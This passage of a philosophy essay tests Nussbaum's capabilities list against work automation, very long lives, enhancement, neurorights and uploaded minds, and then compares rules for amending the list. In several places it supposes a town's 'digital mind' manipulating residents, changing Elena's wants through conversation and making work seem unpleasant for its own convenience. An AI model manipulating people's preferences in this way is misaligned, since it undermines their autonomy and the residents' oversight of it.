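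If no employer hired human beings, people would still have the right to seek employment on an equal basis, but it would do very little for them. All the residents of a town could apply on equal terms and nobody would suffer discrimination, so an inspector could mark the item as secure even though none of them could get a job.

Whether residents would have lost anything depends on what work gave them. Ruan points out that besides pay, work structures people's time and gives them an identity, company, status, skills, a chance to contribute, and bargaining power. She separates the loss of paid tasks from the loss of valued roles, and asks which institutions would take over each function of work. A choir or a football club could provide company and structure, and Jayamma might prefer either to carrying bricks.

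Other items on the list already cover companionship and skills, but none covers income. Nussbaum treats money as a means, and in a wage economy most people can get it by working. If wages disappeared, an equal right to hold property would do little for residents if one company owned all the machines and nobody else could afford to buy them. The property clause would need to guarantee each resident a secure share of what the machines produce.

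Bargaining power is harder to replace. Workers who can strike can put pressure on a government that ignores their votes. If the economy doesn't need their labour, all 100 residents could strike and the machines' owner would lose nothing. The town would then depend more on other ways of controlling powerful parties, such as the ability to switch suppliers.

Most of the list would stay as it is, and play would become easier to secure. Education would stay on the list because Nussbaum never justified it by the needs of employers. But employers who no longer needed skilled staff would have less reason to support schools, so the town might have to defend education more actively.

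### Very long lives

"Normal length" has no fixed meaning. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025) reports the philosopher Ingemar Patrick Linden's view that the maximum human lifespan is an accident of evolution and could as easily have been 50 years or 500.

Suppose a treatment lets 10 of a town's 100 residents live to 300, while the other 90 die at 80. Someone who dies at 80 then dies early compared with the average lifespan, which is 102, but not compared with the typical resident, who still dies at 80. Neither comparison shows what the town owes her. It would be better to ask how long a life the town could make possible for everyone. If it could afford the treatment for all 100, the 90 have a claim to it.

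Nobody would have to take an anti-ageing treatment, since the list protects people's ability to do things without requiring them to do them. But people might also need a protected freedom to stop the treatment after 200 years and grow old, without losing their homes or their doctors.

Reproductive choice would be harder to protect. A town that stays at 100 residents has room for about five births every four years if people live to 80, but only one every eight years if they live to 800. Property would also need new rules. At 2% interest after inflation, €1,000 grows to about €3,300 in 60 years but to about €380,000 in 300 years. The oldest residents could own nearly everything and hold every public office, and younger residents' equal right to buy land or stand for the council would be worth little.

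A deeper worry is that many of the things on the list might lose their value in a life without limits. Nussbaum's essay "Transcending Humanity" (1990) discusses Odysseus's choice, in Homer's *Odyssey*, to go home to his mortal wife rather than stay with the goddess Calypso and become immortal. Nussbaum argued that human achievements and attachments get their point from human limits. Athletic contests, for example, make sense only for beings whose bodies restrict what they can do. Striving to do better within the human condition seemed to her a coherent aim, but trying to leave it altogether did not.

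She pressed the point further in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), writing that without mortality we would see "the death of value as we know it". Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, sets out her reasons:

- Courage is a way of acting in the face of death.
- Moderation matters because excess can make us ill and eventually kill us.
- Justice and generosity concern the distribution of things people need to stay alive.
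- If children could survive without their parents, family ties would become optional and playful, like those among Homer's gods.

Fischer replied that immortal people could still show courage in the face of terrible pain, disfigurement or separation from those they love. Their children would still need protection from physical and psychological damage, and who had a decent standard of living could still depend on whether goods were distributed fairly. He added that publishing papers would still take effort, and imagined the humiliation of a philosopher who had lived for centuries and published only one paper in a leading journal.

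Fischer seems to be right, and Nussbaum's earlier work supports him. *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*, in First Things, quotes her as writing that there is no courage without "the risk of death or of serious damage". People who never aged could still suffer serious damage. In a later lecture in the University of Chicago's *Chicago's Best Ideas* series, Nussbaum said the arguments of "Younger Martha", her 1994 self, were flawed.

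Ending ageing would not end death. If accidents and violence killed one person in 1,000 each year, people would live for 1,000 years on average, and about 10% would die within any century. The argument about immortality therefore gives little reason to expect that love or practical reason would lose their point in a life of 300 years.

The philosopher Hans Jonas, quoted in *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (2024), argued that people could go on indefinitely only by losing their past, and their identity with it, or by living entirely in the past. Someone who has forgotten why she chose her plans can hardly examine them, so a town with very old residents might have to count memory as part of practical reason.

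### Altered bodies and minds

Human enhancement means using technology to improve people's abilities beyond what treating an illness requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* explains that it involves trade-offs because it aims at particular traits rather than whole persons. A drug that sharpened concentration might leave someone less interested in play or company. A list of separate capabilities helps here because gains in one cannot hide losses in another.

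Several writers have proposed using Nussbaum's list to assess attempts to change human beings. *Perfection and ethics of human enhancement* suggests that the central capabilities can define what is human about human enhancement, so that each intervention can be judged morally. *Human nature and the transhuman* (2023) uses the capability approach to seek limits on transforming human nature.

In *Can we use the capabilities approach to evaluate human enhancement?*, Neiders examines the bioethicist Johann Roduit's claim that the list can guide enhancement as well as restrict it. Neiders objects that the list could guide enhancement only if we could maximise the central capabilities. It is hard to say what twice as much affiliation would be, or why anyone should want it. Nussbaum's list sets thresholds, so it gives a reason to reject an alteration that leaves someone below one, but it is much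 less help in deciding whether people with good memories should have even better ones.

The disagreement becomes sharper when parents choose for their children. Habermas feared that parents who selected their children's genes would restrict the lives open to them. Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies that a healthier and more talented child would have more options than one whose genes were left to chance. On a capability standard, whether genetic selection expands or restricts a child's options depends on the trait. Resistance to disease is useful in almost any life, but a body built for long-distance running might suit the parents' plans much better than the child's.

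The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thinks capability theorists go wrong when they treat technology only as a means to fixed capabilities, because technology also changes what people count as a capability. If human beings had wings, he suggests, we might come to see flying as part of bodily integrity, and think that a person without wings had had their integrity violated. He wants us to imagine the forms of life that a technology would create, and to keep reinterpreting the capabilities.

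Suppose 95 of a town's 100 residents get wings and start building shops on cliff ledges without stairs. The architecture would disable the other five, much as a lack of ramps disables people in wheelchairs. The town could install lifts or offer everyone wings. If it offered only wings, the five would have to alter their bodies to use the shops.

Coeckelbergh is right that the meaning of an item can change, but the danger is that a company that sells wings could change the standard by which people judge its product. The town should therefore keep a record of what each item used to mean and make anyone who proposes a new meaning explain what the old meaning would no longer protect.

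### Mental integrity and cognitive liberty

The five wingless residents need a protected freedom to refuse alteration, which Nussbaum's list doesn't name. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) discusses a similar freedom for the brain, "cognitive liberty", which the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz defines as a right to use neurotechnology to alter one's mental states and to refuse such use. *Neurorights* (2026) describes cognitive liberty as one of four rights in the most influential current framework. The table compares these four rights with Nussbaum's items.

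| Proposed right | What it protects | Nearest item on the list | What it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | Deciding whether to use neurotechnology | Practical reason | An explicit right to refuse |
| Mental privacy | Information about a person's brain and mental states | Freedom from unwarranted search | Protection against inferences about what someone thinks |
| Mental integrity | The mind, against harmful interference | Bodily integrity | Protection against harm that leaves no injury to the body |
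| Psychological continuity | A person's identity over time | Practical reason | Protection against becoming someone else |

The town could cover mental privacy and mental integrity by rewording existing items. The right to refuse is closer to a real addition, because a person might be able to reason well about an implant and still have no practical way to turn it down. The right to alter one's own mind needs more care, because Elena could use it to have her interest in politics removed, possibly on the advice of the digital mind. The earlier test of whether she could still examine the change and undo it would apply to her request.

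Chile has gone furthest in law, amending its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and the information derived from it. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* describes a later case involving Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped start the reform. Girardi used a headset made by the American company Emotiv that recorded his brain activity. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the company's storage of his data violated his mental integrity and privacy, and ordered it to delete the data.

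But in 2024 Chile's public health authority concluded that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv offered it for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment. This left unclear who should supervise the scores and profiles that software derives from such recordings. By April 2026, a bill with detailed rules had passed the Senate and was before a committee of the lower house. Some commentators think ordinary privacy law could have supported much of the court's decision without the amendment.

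UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for use at work to be strictly voluntary, with a right to opt out at any time, and opposes using neurotechnology to enhance healthy children's performance. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* adds that states should forbid direct or indirect pressure on people to use enhancements. This would support the residents who don't want wings, but the recommendation is not legally binding and covers only technology that interacts with the nervous system. UN News (2025) explains freedom of thought in the recommendation as people keeping control over their mind and body.

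These protections concentrate on devices and data, which makes them easier to enforce but leaves a gap. The digital mind changed what Elena wanted by talking to her, with no need for a headset. UNESCO's text is closer to her case than Chile's amendment because it also covers data such as eye movements and heart rate, and recommends that states address nudging and recommender systems. But a list that protected her brain signals and not her practical reason would not cover most of what happened to her.

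### People running as software

Suppose it becomes possible to copy a person's mind into a computer and run it there. If the copy were conscious and were the same person, several items on the list would need new wording, but nobody knows whether it would be either.

If a company stops running Elena but keeps her file, she may not have died, but she is no longer living, so the life item would have to protect her from indefinite pauses as well as deletion. She would need reliable electricity and hardware instead of food and shelter. Assault would include editing her memories, or copying her without permission and mistreating the copy. Relations with other species would still require living animals and plants, because she could not have such a relationship with a deer that is only simulated scenery. She could perhaps reach living ones through a robot or a camera.

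The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), describes copied minds that run faster or slower depending on how much computing power they can pay for. If Elena could afford only a hundredth of normal speed, an hour's council meeting would last 36 seconds for her. She could have a vote and still be unable to follow the debate. The list's political item would therefore have to include a minimum speed. It would also need a rule about how many votes a person and her copies have.

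The most obvious omission from the list is control over one's own running. The owner of the computer running Elena could take away all her capabilities by switching it off. An owner who had promised never to do so would be in the position of Pettit's generous ruler, but Elena, unlike the ruler's subjects, could not leave. She would need a legal right to move to another computer, another computer actually available to her, and some assurance that the first owner had not kept a copy of her.

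### Whether the justification survives

Nussbaum bases her list of human capabilities on the idea of a life worthy of human dignity. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) and *Justice for Animals* (2023), she later ties dignity to each creature's own form of life and argues that an animal should be able to flourish as the kind of creature it is. A dolphin, for example, needs company and open water, but not a vote. People who know a species well should help to work out its list.

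This extends the approach far beyond human beings, but it requires a characteristic form of life to study. If only five people had wings, and each had different wings, nobody could observe how people with wings normally live. A copied mind belongs to no species, unless we classify it by its origin.

A separate list for each new kind of person would fit their needs more closely, but it would also make it easy for a government to offer them less, by declaring that people who run as software don't need property or politics. Nussbaum saw a similar risk for people with severe disabilities. She kept a single list for all human citizens, partly because a society with a lower standard for some would stop trying to help them too soon. The same reasoning supports applying the human list to altered people at first, and changing an item only when it clearly no longer serves a purpose for them.

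Many of the moral judgements that support the list would still apply if human lives changed radically. Our judgement that humiliation is wrong doesn't depend on the victim's body, so it would apply equally to people with wings. Judgements about hunger would not apply to people who existed as software, but a judgement about leaving someone helpless might replace them.

An agency-based foundation, such as Gewirth's or Claassen's, adapts more easily. Anyone who acts for purposes needs whatever makes action possible, which is food for one person and electricity for another, so the list can be respecified without knowing what is normal for the species. The argument still supports freedom, security and practical reason, but still offers little support for play or relations with animals. It may also include too many beings. If the town's digital mind acts for purposes of its own, Gewirth's argument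 gives it the same rights as the residents, whether or not it can feel anything. Ruan limits her theory to people and the planet for now, but says that credible evidence of feelings or moral standing in AI systems would require revising whose flourishing counts.

Sen's approach needs no account of human nature, because citizens choose the capabilities themselves. They could add a minimum speed as easily as he added internet access. But the reasoning gets harder as the participants become less alike. In his example, four people who weigh literacy against health agree on the better package because each values health more. If we add a resident who runs as software and values literacy twice as much as health, they no longer all agree. People with very different lives might still agree on protections such as free speech, but they would probably agree on less. If some of them also thought a hundred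 times faster than others, they could finish the discussion before the others understood the question.

An appeal to dignity therefore still supports much of the list but gives less precise guidance on the details. An appeal to agency supports a shorter list for a wider range of beings, and public reasoning can support almost any list the participants agree on. Practical reason has good support under all three, which is a good reason to protect it while people debate the rest.

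### Testing four rules for amendment

A list that nobody could amend would keep guaranteeing things that no longer meant much, such as a normal lifespan. But if the list followed residents' wishes, whoever shaped those wishes could dismantle it.

To compare rules for amendment, suppose machines have done all the town's work for 20 years. Nobody has applied for a job in the last 10 years, and all 100 residents said in a survey that they don't want one. A resident proposes deleting the right to seek work. The residents may prefer their new lives, or the digital mind may have made work seem unpleasant because it finds human colleagues inconvenient.

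**Easier addition than deletion.** Here a higher voting threshold makes no difference, since even a rule of unanimity would let the deletion through.

A stronger version would allow a deletion only if other items already protected everything important that the old one did. Anyone proposing to delete work from the list would have to go through what work used to provide and show which item now protected each part. Affiliation might already cover companionship. If nothing had replaced workers' bargaining power, the deletion would fail, however many people wanted it.

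The wording of the replacements is the weak point. The digital mind might suggest replacing the right to seek work with "being able to feel useful", and then make residents feel useful without giving them anything to do. That item would fail the earlier test because a change in residents' feelings could satisfy it. "Being able to do things that other people rely on" is better because an inspector can check whether anyone relies on what residents do.

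The town could consult residents who had jobs before the machines came, since they have lived both with and without work. Nussbaum similarly appeals to women who have gained capabilities and would not go back.

A woman who hated working in a brick kiln may be glad to have left, but that does not show that work is worthless. The misery of unemployed people in an ordinary economy would not show that a life without work is bad, because they lost their pay as well. The best evidence would come from people who had a job they could respect and later lived without one on a secure income. If some of them would still go back, the right to work protects something for them, even if most would not.

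For some changes, there may be nobody who can reliably compare life before and after. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* questions whether anyone can compare mortal and ageless lives well enough to draw firm conclusions. Someone with a brain implant has lived both with and without it, but the implant may also have altered her judgement of which was better. Her opinion would be more trustworthy if she still held it after switching the implant off for a while.

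A waiting period gives residents time to discover what they have lost, but in this case evidence also disappears as the residents who have worked die. Suppose the town's residents are spread evenly over the ages from 0 to 80, and everyone starts work at 20. When the machines arrive, 75% of residents have worked. After t years the share is (60 − t)/80, so it falls to 50% after 20 years and to zero after 60. If the town waited two generations before deciding, it would have almost no residents left who had worked.

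So the town should collect testimony at the start of the delay and offer some young people real work during it. If 30 of them tried the work for a year and 4 wanted to continue, the survey would have been misleading, because respondents were judging something they had never known. The town would also have to specify in the rule whose time counts. A ten-year delay would feel like 1,000 years to a resident running at a hundred times normal speed, and someone who had been paused might miss it entirely.

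The town could let most residents live without work while keeping some available for anyone who wants it. This rule helps people who change their minds, and the digital mind cannot satisfy it by changing what residents want. It also takes the most resources, because the work must come with colleagues and produce something that somebody wants. Nussbaum's item includes relationships of mutual recognition with other workers, so a man who spends his days alone digging a hole that a machine fills in at night does not have what the item protects.

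The town might therefore reserve some real tasks for people, such as looking after children, judging disputes and auditing the digital mind. Auditing would help residents keep some of the skills they need to take back control. But the town shouldn't let people do a dangerous job badly just to preserve the option. The right to seek work on an equal basis doesn't entitle anyone to perform surgery without the necessary skill.

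If the option stays open, however, deleting the right would achieve little. It would save no money, and it would let the town withdraw something it now owes its residents. The town would do better to keep the right and reword it, so that residents can take part in work that others rely on, but their income and political voice don't depend on doing so. A resident who never wants a job would lose nothing. The digital mind could still ask for the right to be deleted in another 20 years, but it would have to make its case to some people who had worked.
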